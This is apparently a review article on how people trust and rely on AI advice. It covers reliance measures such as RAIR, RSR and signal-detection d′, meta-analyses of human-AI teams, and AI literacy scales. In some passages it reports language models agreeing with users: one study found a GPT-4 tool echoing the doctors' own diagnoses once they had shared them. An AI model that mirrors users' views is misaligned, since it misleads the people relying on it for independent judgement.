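# Human factors in trust and reliance on AI advice: AI literacy, cognitive bias, tutorials and performance feedback

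## Deciding with advice from an AI system

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice by recommending an answer, and a person makes the final decision. Doctors work this way when software flags a possible disease on a scan, as do lenders who consult a computed credit risk before granting a loan. Because AI systems make mistakes, the result depends both on the quality of the advice and on whether the person follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Human factors research deals with the person's part in these decisions.

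*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment that used a test of logical reasoning. In one question, a physician observes that prescriptions for ulcer medicine are much rarer in the physician's home country than in two countries of similar size, although people in all three face the same causes of ulcers. The physician concludes that the home country has fewer ulcers per head. The task is to choose which of four further facts would most strengthen this argument. The best choice is that ulcer patients in the home country are just as likely to get a prescription as those in the other two, since this rules out the possibility that ulcers are common there but often go untreated. Another option, that the home country has a better system for reporting prescriptions, is tempting.

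The participant picks an option. An AI system then recommends one, and the participant can stay or switch. In this experiment the AI was right on four of every six questions, so someone who always followed it would get four in six right. Someone who never followed it would get the same score as working alone. To do better than both, a person needs discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

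### One-stage and two-stage procedures

Researchers use two main procedures to study how people decide with AI advice. In the one-stage procedure, the question and the AI advice appear together, and the person answers once. In the two-stage procedure, the person answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that decision scientists call the two-stage procedure the "Judge Advisor System". He et al. chose the two-stage procedure for the ulcer question partly because earlier work suggested that people tend to make up their own minds before considering a system's recommendation.

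The one-stage procedure resembles products that show their output from the start. With a comparison group that gets no advice, researchers can also use it to measure the average effect of having the AI. But when an individual answer matches the AI's, they cannot tell whether the person followed the advice or reached the same answer unaided.

People can make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by its advice, which matters when researchers count errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. When the advice appeared at once, participants gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 2.12% of their decisions. In another block of trials, the same people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted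 theirs. They switched to the AI's wrong answer in 0.9% of these decisions, and in a further 1.92% they had made the AI's mistake before seeing any advice. The counts are small, since the AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each block, but they show that when advice appears at once, the shared errors can include many that people would have made on their own.

Researchers can also use people's recorded first answers to set a benchmark for their decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes how to calculate the best result possible from the combined information in those answers and the AI's recommendations, then compare people's actual decisions with that result.

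A drawback of the two-stage procedure is that asking people for a first answer changes how they use the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start (the one-stage group), and eight saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis (the two-stage group). When the AI flagged a finding, the one-stage group reported it 71% of the time and the two-stage group 65%. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, the one-stage group was slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The one-stage group seems to have been readier to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, although with so few participants the gaps in accuracy are close to the margin of error.

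The radiologists who gave their own diagnosis first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. Kokje's participants, who were members of the public, switched in 44% of disagreements. So some people stick to a first answer more than others, but a two-stage experiment may well understate how much people would rely on the same AI in a one-stage product. Neither study found a significant difference in overall accuracy between the procedures, and Steyvers and Kumar describe the earlier evidence as mixed.

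Language models add a complication, because their advice can change in response to the person. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some doctors consulted the model first, while others made their own assessment and then pasted it into the chat with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. Even so, in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The agreement between the model and doctors who shared their assessments was therefore partly due to the model repeating their diagnoses. To get independent judgements from a person and a chatbot, researchers have to keep the person's first answer out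 of the conversation.

### Complementary performance

The most ambitious reason to pair a person with an AI is that the two together might do better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, or synergy. Write H for the person's accuracy alone, A for the AI's, and T for the accuracy of the person with the AI's advice. Complementary performance requires

T > max(H, A).

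An easier standard, T > H, requires only that the person perform better with the AI than alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this augmentation.

A person can achieve augmentation with no judgement of the advice at all, by copying an AI that is better at the task. Complementary performance takes more. Suppose someone follows the AI on a share r of cases, picked without regard to whether the advice is right. Their expected accuracy is

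rA + (1 − r)H,

which can never exceed the better of A and H. To rise above both, the person has to switch more readily when the AI would correct them than when it would mislead them.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People working with AI performed substantially better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

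Despite this average, the combination of person and AI did better than either alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy. This count includes small and statistically insignificant advantages, and several results may come from one experiment, so the count is only a rough measure of how often people and AI complement each other.

When people were better than the AI at a task, people working with the AI tended to outperform either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they tended to do worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people the same kind of help on different tasks from an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with advice. They would have done equally well by copying the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and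 using their own answers for the rest. People classifying images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. Random copying could not have produced that gain, because the AI was less accurate than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, but the meta-analysis did not test this directly.

Steyvers and Kumar point out two possible sources of a shortfall. There may have been nothing to gain, because the AI was far better or because the person and the AI failed on the same cases, or the person may have missed a gain that was available. Kokje's two-stage data can be used to separate the two. Participants' own first answer was right on 74% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, so a person who always chose correctly between their own first answer and the AI's would have scored about 98%. Participants scored 93.2%,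 barely above the AI's 92.5%. Of the five points they missed, they lost about four by rejecting right advice and one by accepting wrong advice.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) offers newer evidence on whether generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, has changed these results. It is a meta-analysis in which AI agents search for studies, code them and update the findings. Its release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results inform the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself, and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses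 overlap, and the newer one includes writing and other creative work as well as decisions, so the difference between them shouldn't be read as a decline. *AutoAnalysis* also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

There may be reasons to keep a person involved even when the AI alone would be more accurate. The law or professional ethics may demand a human decision, and preventing a few very serious errors can justify a small loss in average accuracy.

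### Origins of the research

The concern that people use machines too much or too little predates today's AI advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) traces it back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who described misuse of automation (relying on it too heavily) and disuse (neglecting it) as opposite failures. Lee and See's influential 2004 account of trust in automation treats trust as an attitude and distinguishes it from what people then do.

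Psychologists then studied advice from algorithms, such as statistical forecasts. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. By contrast, Logg and colleagues later reported that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. Researchers have tried to reconcile the two findings by looking at the task, the user's expertise and how studies describe the adviser.

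Researchers built on this work in experiments with machine-learning advice, though many of these experiments simulated the advice. The 2024 meta-analysis included 370 results, 65 of which came from simulated advisers. Simulation lets researchers set how often the AI is right, but Steyvers and Kumar warn that it leaves out an important property of real systems, whose errors partly overlap with people's. If the simulated errors are independent of the participant's, combining the AI's judgments with the participant's can improve accuracy more than it would in practice.

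Language models have changed the kind of advice AI gives. A chatbot's reply may be right in one part and wrong in another, which makes it harder to judge. Ibrahim and colleagues say its fluent, confident tone and its tendency to agree with the user also make it harder to judge. Yet most experiments still consist of a single exchange in which the AI gives a prediction and the user accepts or overrides it, according to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of conversational advice.

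### Four influences on the decision

Ibrahim and colleagues draw on models in which a person weighs how likely the AI is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Four human factors can shift the person's estimates of those two likelihoods.

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and critically evaluate AI systems. It most directly affects how people judge the AI. Someone who knows that a language model's false statements can read as fluently as its true ones has a reason to check its answers. The same knowledge could also make a person more comfortable with AI and quicker to accept its recommendations.

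Biases can distort either estimate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite contrary evidence. Overestimating one's own performance has the opposite effect. For example, a participant who feels sure of the reporting-system answer to the ulcer question has little reason to switch when the AI recommends the correct one.

Tutorials give people instruction or practice before they start making decisions. They can teach users about the task, the AI's weak points or their own errors. But a lesson about the AI's mistakes may make them suspicious of all its advice, including correct advice.

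Performance feedback shows people how often, or on which cases, they or the AI were right. People who reject good advice may never find out that it was good unless they get this feedback. It lets them correct their estimates of their own accuracy and the AI's, although they may give a visible mistake by the AI more weight than its record justifies.

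## Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that the AI will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. For example, He and colleagues used two parts of a standard questionnaire called Trust in Automation. One measures trust in the system, and the other measures propensity to trust, a general readiness to trust automated systems that people have before an experiment begins. In the logic experiment, this propensity strongly influenced how much participants trusted the AI, while a tutorial changed their trust scores little.

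A person relies on an AI's advice when their final decision follows it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. These terms all describe observed behaviour rather than how the person feels about the system.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and one can be high while the other is low. Imagine a pharmacist who doubts the software that checks prescriptions but accepts every recommendation because the queue is long and there is no time to look anything up. If some of the recommendations are wrong, the pharmacist is over-relying on the software. A warning about its faults would do little good, because the pharmacist already doubts it, but more time might help. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure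 trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust, and that they can also trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

Some researchers use the word "trust" for reliance as well. Some call the acceptance of advice "demonstrated trust", to distinguish it from the "perceived trust" that people report. In a 2019 experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan measured trust by how often participants accepted the AI's answers, which is reliance by the definitions above.

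### How well trust scores predict behaviour

The distinction between trust and reliance would matter little in practice if trust scores closely predicted behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared trust scores with behaviour in a fact-checking task. The 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model gave a verdict of true or false on each claim, with a percentage for its certainty. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and then chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research". At the end, they completed a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

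People with higher trust scores used the AI's verdicts more often (r = .425). Trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in this use (r² = .181). The relationship is too weak to predict what a particular person will do, which is a problem for anyone building systems that adapt to a user's trust.

The true correlation could be higher or lower. Eight decisions give only a rough measure of a person's habits, which tends to weaken a correlation. But the questionnaire came last, so people may have based their reported trust partly on what they had just done, which could strengthen it. The correlation also covers the use of all verdicts, right or wrong, so it does not show whether people with more trust were better at choosing which verdicts to use.

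The reported statistics also contradict each other. Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups that saw different explanations, and they report a negative correlation between trust and use of the verdicts in every group (−.35, −.17 and −.35). But the groups had nearly the same average trust and used the verdicts at similar rates, so these correlations could not produce the positive overall correlation of .425. One set of figures must have the wrong sign. The positive correlation fits the other results better, since people with higher trust based their decisions on the documents less often (r = −.29) and used the AI's explanations more often (r = .26). One participant also wrote that they had to check the system's claims because they didn't trust it.

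The January 2026 version of the study calls the questionnaire score "trust", while the published version calls it "subjective reliance". Sun (2026) reprints the published version in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The correlation of .425 between "subjective reliance" and following advice is therefore the same result under another name, and readers who see both should count it only once.

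People's other opinions of an AI can be just as poor a guide to their behaviour. Participants who saw an explanation in ordinary language rated it more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict (3.8 and 3.9 for the two kinds of explanation, against 3.3, on a five-point scale). But they used the verdicts about as often as participants without an explanation, and their trust scores were no different.

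### Counting agreements and switches

To study reliance directly, researchers count decisions. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

This mixes influence with coincidence. In a two-stage procedure, researchers can look only at the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

switch fraction = decisions switched to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

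The switch fraction shows how readily someone gives way, but not whether they were wise to do so. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two further measures in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the conditions for each case. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

RAIR = cases in which the person then changed to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

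Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse:

RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a person answers 20 questions and disagrees with the AI on ten. The AI is right in six of the disagreements, and the person switches to its answer in three of them. The person is right in the other four but switches in one. RAIR is 3/6, or 0.50, and RSR is 3/4, or 0.75. The switch fraction is 4/10, or 0.40. If the person keeps the ten shared answers, the agreement fraction is 14/20, or 0.70, although the advice changed only four answers.

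Someone who faces the same disagreements and always switches to the AI's answer has an RAIR of 1, an RSR of 0 and a switch fraction of 1. The RAIR alone would make this person's reliance look perfect. Yet both people get six answers out of ten right, the selective one by making three good switches and correctly keeping their own answer three times, the other by copying the AI. The selective person showed some judgement but rejected too much good advice to score higher than the person who always switched.

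According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, Schemmer and colleagues treated RSR and RAIR as a pair and called reliance appropriate if the pair produced complementary performance. By that standard, neither person in the example relies appropriately, because each would have done equally well by always following the AI. The standard is still easier to meet than getting every case right.

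### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

RAIR and RSR often move in opposite directions, because a person who becomes more willing to accept advice will accept more of both correct and incorrect advice. Signal detection theory can separate this willingness from discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Its basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to work with automated aids, uses two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

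For advice, the curves show how convincing each recommendation seems to the person, with one curve for right advice and the other for wrong advice. Right advice seems more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is very persuasive and some right advice looks doubtful. Discrimination is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The person's acceptance threshold is how convincing advice must seem before they accept it. Raising the threshold reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, and d′ stays the same.

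The calculation needs two rates. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the hit rate, H, as the probability of accepting correct advice, and the false-alarm rate, F, as the probability of accepting incorrect advice. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.25) is −0.67. The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold: above zero the person leans towards rejecting advice, below zero towards accepting it.

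For disagreements in which either the person or the AI is right, H equals RAIR and F equals 1 − RSR. The selective person in the example accepted 50% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice, so d′ is 0 − (−0.67) = 0.67 and c is 0.34. The table compares this person with others who face the same mix of disagreements, with the AI right in six and wrong in four. The last column gives each person's expected number of right answers out of ten.

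| Person | RAIR | RSR | Switch fraction | d′ | c | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective person in the example | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 6.0 |
| Same discrimination, lower threshold | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.34 | 6.5 |
| Better discrimination, neutral threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.35 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Always switches | 1 | 0 | 1 | none | lowest possible | 6.0 |
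| Never switches | 0 | 1 | 0 | none | highest possible | 4.0 |

A lower threshold for accepting advice would have raised the selective person's score by half an answer, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. The best threshold depends on how often the advice is right and how serious each kind of mistake is. Better discrimination between right and wrong advice brings a larger gain, and it raises RAIR without lowering RSR.

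The formula fails for someone who always or never switches, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. Researchers avoid this with a small correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses signal detection to test whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, adds half a case to each count and one to each total. For the person who always switches, the corrected rates are 6.5/7 and 4.5/5, which give a d′ of 0.18 even though this person made no distinctions. The value is above zero only because there were six cases of one kind and four of the other, so a small d′ from a handful of decisions deserves little weight. Some papers, such as *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), report the threshold as β instead of c. A β of 1 is neutral, and higher values mean greater reluctance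 to say yes.

The distinction changes how one reads experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but acceptance of incorrect advice also rose slightly, from 60.0% to 62.3%. The paper reports gains in appropriate reliance of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, and takes them as support for its hypothesis that explanations help. However, when most advice is right, people can raise their score for appropriate reliance just by accepting more of it. The acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, and the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice (p = .387). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

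*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern. Explanations that showed examples led to higher RAIR than explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lower RSR than no explanation. A lower acceptance threshold would produce both results. Among participants with high ability, by contrast, RAIR and RSR were both higher on complex cases than on simple ones, which is consistent with better discrimination.

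In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. If "do more research" counts as a rejection, d′ is about 0.99 and c is −0.13, which is close to neutral. Across the three explanation groups, d′ ranges only from 0.98 to 1.03, so there is no sign that the explanations improved discrimination, though these group averages may hide large differences between people.

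Participants in that experiment gave no first answers and judged the verdict directly. In ordinary one-stage experiments, researchers have to infer how often people accepted the advice. *Beyond AI advice* infers this using a comparison group without AI advice. If 40% of people get a question right unaided and 70% get it right when the AI recommends the correct answer, the advice changed the answers of 30% of people out of a possible 60%, so the estimated hit rate is 0.5.

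### Good decisions that turn out badly

All these measures judge a decision by whether the advice was right, which people do not know when they decide. Suppose an AI has correctly diagnosed 95 of the last 100 scans of a certain type, and the doctor using it has correctly diagnosed 80. A new scan looks ordinary, and the doctor finds nothing wrong with the AI's reasoning and accepts its diagnosis, which turns out to be wrong. This is over-reliance by the usual definition, but a doctor who rejected advice under such conditions would make more mistakes in the long run.

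In 2023, Fok and Weld named the two ways of judging the case. "Outcome-graded" reliance is judged by whether the advice was right. "Strategy-graded" reliance is judged by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew. The doctor's reliance was appropriate only by the second standard. Most experiments use outcomes, which are easier to score, so over-reliance in their results means that people followed wrong advice, which need not have been careless.

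Outcomes can mislead even over many decisions. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions on which the AI is right 80 times. Someone who accepted every recommendation would make 20 mistakes. Someone who rejected 12 of the 80 right recommendations and accepted 14 of the 20 wrong ones would make 26. Most of those 26 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which seems to call for more scepticism, even though this person would have done better by accepting everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, identifies this contradiction in published experiments, where human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone and researchers still named over-reliance as the main cause.

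Guo and colleagues propose a strategy-graded measure. They define the reliance level as the switch fraction expressed as a probability, which is the probability that a person's final decision follows the AI when the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own. They then calculate how often an ideally rational person would switch if they knew the odds that each side was right on every case. A person who switches more often than that over-relies, and one who switches less often under-relies. Over-reliance on this definition is a property of a person's overall switching rate, so it can't be identified from a single decision.

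Switching at the right rate is not enough, because a person may switch on the wrong cases. The framework therefore compares four scores:

- R₀, the baseline: the better of always following the AI and never following it
- R, the benchmark: the score of the ideally rational person
- Rₘ: the best score possible for someone who switches as often as the real person did
- B: the real person's score

From these come two losses, each as a share of the most that good judgement could add:

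reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Suppose the same ten disagreements fall into two recognisable types. The AI has an 80% chance of being right on five of the questions and a 40% chance on the other five. The rational person follows the AI on the first five and keeps their own answer on the rest, for an expected seven right answers (R = 7). Always following the AI gives an expected six (R₀ = 6). The selective person switched four times. The best four switches would all be on questions of the first type, for an expected 6.4 right answers (Rₘ = 6.4), but the person got six (B = 6). The reliance loss is therefore 0.6 and the discrimination loss 0.4, which together cancel the whole benefit of having a person involved.

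The person who always switches also gets six, but their reliance loss is 1 and their discrimination loss is 0, because someone who switches every time has no choice left about where to switch. A person who shows no discrimination can therefore have a discrimination loss of 0, so this measure is not another version of d′.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed three earlier experiments in this way. One was a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues that used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants did better with advice than they or the AI did alone. Explanations helped them when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The re-analysis confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on,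 so telling participants to be more cautious would have recovered almost none of it.

In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational person gained little from the participants' answers, so complementary performance was hardly possible, whatever the participants did. The groups could still be compared, and people who learned the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlighted words in the review, but a smaller discrimination loss.

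The remaining experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. In the original analysis, accuracy did not clearly differ between people who predicted first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. In the re-analysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their rate of switching to the AI's prediction closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to switch.

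The benchmark is hard to estimate because nobody knows the true odds for each question. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed outcomes as the true odds, which overstates what a rational person could achieve. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The two losses are also harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a change meant to reduce one will probably affect the other.

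### Cases that the measures leave out

The reliance level, the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR all exclude questions on which the person and the AI agree from the start. He et al. leave these out because agreement does not clearly indicate reliance. But advice can matter even when it changes no answer. For example, a doctor with a tentative, mistaken diagnosis might have ordered another test if the AI had not confirmed the diagnosis. In the two-stage trials of Kokje et al., people made most of the errors they shared with the AI before seeing any advice. Measures based on switching cannot show how many of those errors people would have caught with more thought or a different adviser.

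RAIR and RSR also leave out disagreements in which the person and the AI are both wrong, which can happen whenever a question has more than two options. In the ulcer question, a person might choose one wrong answer and the AI another. If the person switches to the AI's answer, that counts towards the switch fraction but not towards RAIR or RSR.

RSR and RAIR can rest on very few cases. In a study by He and colleagues, participants answered questions in batches of six, with wrong advice on two. A participant's RSR for a batch therefore rests on at most two cases and can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the participant got both questions wrong unaided, RSR is undefined. The cases also differ from person to person. A skilled participant's RAIR covers the few questions they got wrong unaided, while a weaker participant's covers many easier ones, so a difference between their scores may reflect the questions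 as much as the people. The same problem arises when someone improves at the task between batches.

Numerical estimates require another measure because people can move part of the way towards the advice. This measure, the weight of advice, is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If someone first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130, the weight of advice is 0.3. Like the switch fraction, it measures how much the advice influenced the person, but not whether that influence was warranted.

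When the advice comes from a language model, it may be unclear what counts as accepting it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write two responses to a short story, one analytical and one creative. Each participant had an AI suggestion for one of the tasks. The researchers compared every response with the suggestion for that task, including responses from people who had never seen it. Those responses served as a baseline, since any two texts about the same story will have something in common.

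Responses written with a suggestion were closer to it in vocabulary, sentence structure and positive or negative tone. The average overlap in vocabulary rose from 9.3% to 10.8%. Similarity in meaning also rose, but not significantly. The effect came mainly from the analytical task, in which the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, the suggestion was a list of points, and only the tone of responses was significantly closer to it. Since the task and the format changed together, either or both could explain the difference. Of the 47 participants, 37 said they had used the suggestion, more often for direction than for wording.

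Welzel and Vincent call this adoption rather than over-reliance. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy and did not score the quality of the responses, so they could not say whether using a suggestion made anyone's writing worse. Most writing has no answer key, so RAIR and d′ cannot be calculated for it.

### How far researchers disagree

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments from 2018 onwards that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Only 22 of 729 search results met their criteria. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, among others. Even among these 22, they found three competing views of what appropriate reliance is.

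Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and ignores the person's first answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, the "appropriateness" view. Two used the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which asks whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The review applies all three to the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer:

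| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
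| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Correcting a mistake because of the AI's advice counts as appropriate reliance in the traditional view and as "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. If a person makes the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice and then keeps that answer, this counts as over-reliance in the traditional view, even though the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues' approach excludes this case and three others.

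The studies also differ in what they measure. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and only 8 under-reliance. If an experiment reports only over-reliance, any intervention that makes people less willing to accept advice can look like a success, because the results omit the correct advice that people now reject.

Even studies that all report "over-reliance" may divide by different totals. Warren and colleagues measured it as the share of wrong advice that people accepted. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix is the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. In the example with ten disagreements, the selective person switched to a wrong answer once, so the over-reliance rate is 25% of the four cases of wrong advice but 10% of all ten disagreements. To compare such results across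 studies, readers need the underlying counts, including how often the advice was wrong.

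## AI literacy and what it predicts

In a widely used 2020 definition, Long and Magerko described AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people critically evaluate AI technologies, communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. A year later, Ng and colleagues divided AI literacy into four parts: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and dealing with the ethical issues it raises.

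Both definitions predate ChatGPT. Zhang and Magerko (2025), in *Generative AI Literacy*, argue that generative AI differs enough from older systems to need its own kind of literacy, which they describe as the ability to use it effectively, critically and responsibly.

Broad definitions like these are useful for planning a course but harder to turn into a single score, because they cover at least four things that don't necessarily go together: knowledge of how AI works, confidence in one's skill with it, how much one uses it, and the ability to evaluate a particular output. A lawyer might use a chatbot every day and feel skilled with it, but never have heard that chatbots can invent court cases. A retired statistician might be able to explain how a language model chooses its next word without ever having used one. Either might fail to notice a wrong answer about medicine.

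### What literacy scales measure

Existing measures of AI literacy mostly record whether people believe they have technical skills and know a lot about technology, according to Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people answer eight AI literacy items on a scale from 1 to 7. The items record different things, so the table paraphrases them and sorts them by what they record.

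| Item | What it records | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Can identify the AI technology in products they use | Self-rated knowledge | 4.94 |
| Can use AI skilfully in daily work | Self-rated skill | 5.34 |
| Can choose the best AI product for a task | Self-rated skill | 5.23 |
| Always follows ethical principles when using AI | Self-reported conduct | 5.97 |
| Is never alert to privacy and security issues (reverse-scored) | Self-reported conduct | 5.14 |
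| Is always alert to the abuse of AI | Self-reported conduct | 5.19 |
| How often they use generative AI | Amount of use | 4.69 |
| How familiar they are with generative AI's limitations | Self-rated knowledge | 4.86 |

None of the items involves judging an actual output. The negative wording of the privacy item also caused problems. Fifteen people agreed that they were never alert to privacy and security issues, and answers to this item correlated only weakly with answers to the others (r = .19). Park and colleagues also calculated a score from the other seven items.

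That seven-item score gives equal weight to how often people use AI and how well they know its limits. Suppose two people both answer 5 to the other five items. One never uses generative AI but is extremely familiar with its limitations (1 and 7), while the other uses it constantly and knows nothing about them (7 and 1). Both score 4.71, although the first has much more reason to question a chatbot's answer.

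Park and colleagues split their participants into three AI literacy bands for an exploratory analysis but report no results for them. Their experiment could not have tested appropriate reliance anyway, because participants chose between AI advisers on everyday dilemmas with no right answer, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

Some researchers measure AI literacy separately from experience with AI, which lets them check whether the two predict different outcomes. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) used six items for core literacy (knowledge, evaluation and ethical awareness) and another seven for prior exposure to AI.

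Knowledge tests don't rely on self-rating, so confidence alone doesn't raise a person's score. Tully and colleagues define AI literacy as objective knowledge about AI, including technical concepts, good practice in developing and using it, and legal requirements. They wrote a 25-item test and had Claude and ChatGPT develop a 17-item test that they used in some studies. Such a test might include a question about whether a chatbot looks up each answer in a store of checked facts. But knowledge tests don't measure the ability to evaluate an output, and someone who knows what training data are can still believe a chatbot's false statement about tax law.

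### Literacy and willingness to use AI

In each of four groups surveyed by Tully and colleagues, between 64% and 74% of people expected those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully and colleagues also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose customers with higher AI literacy.

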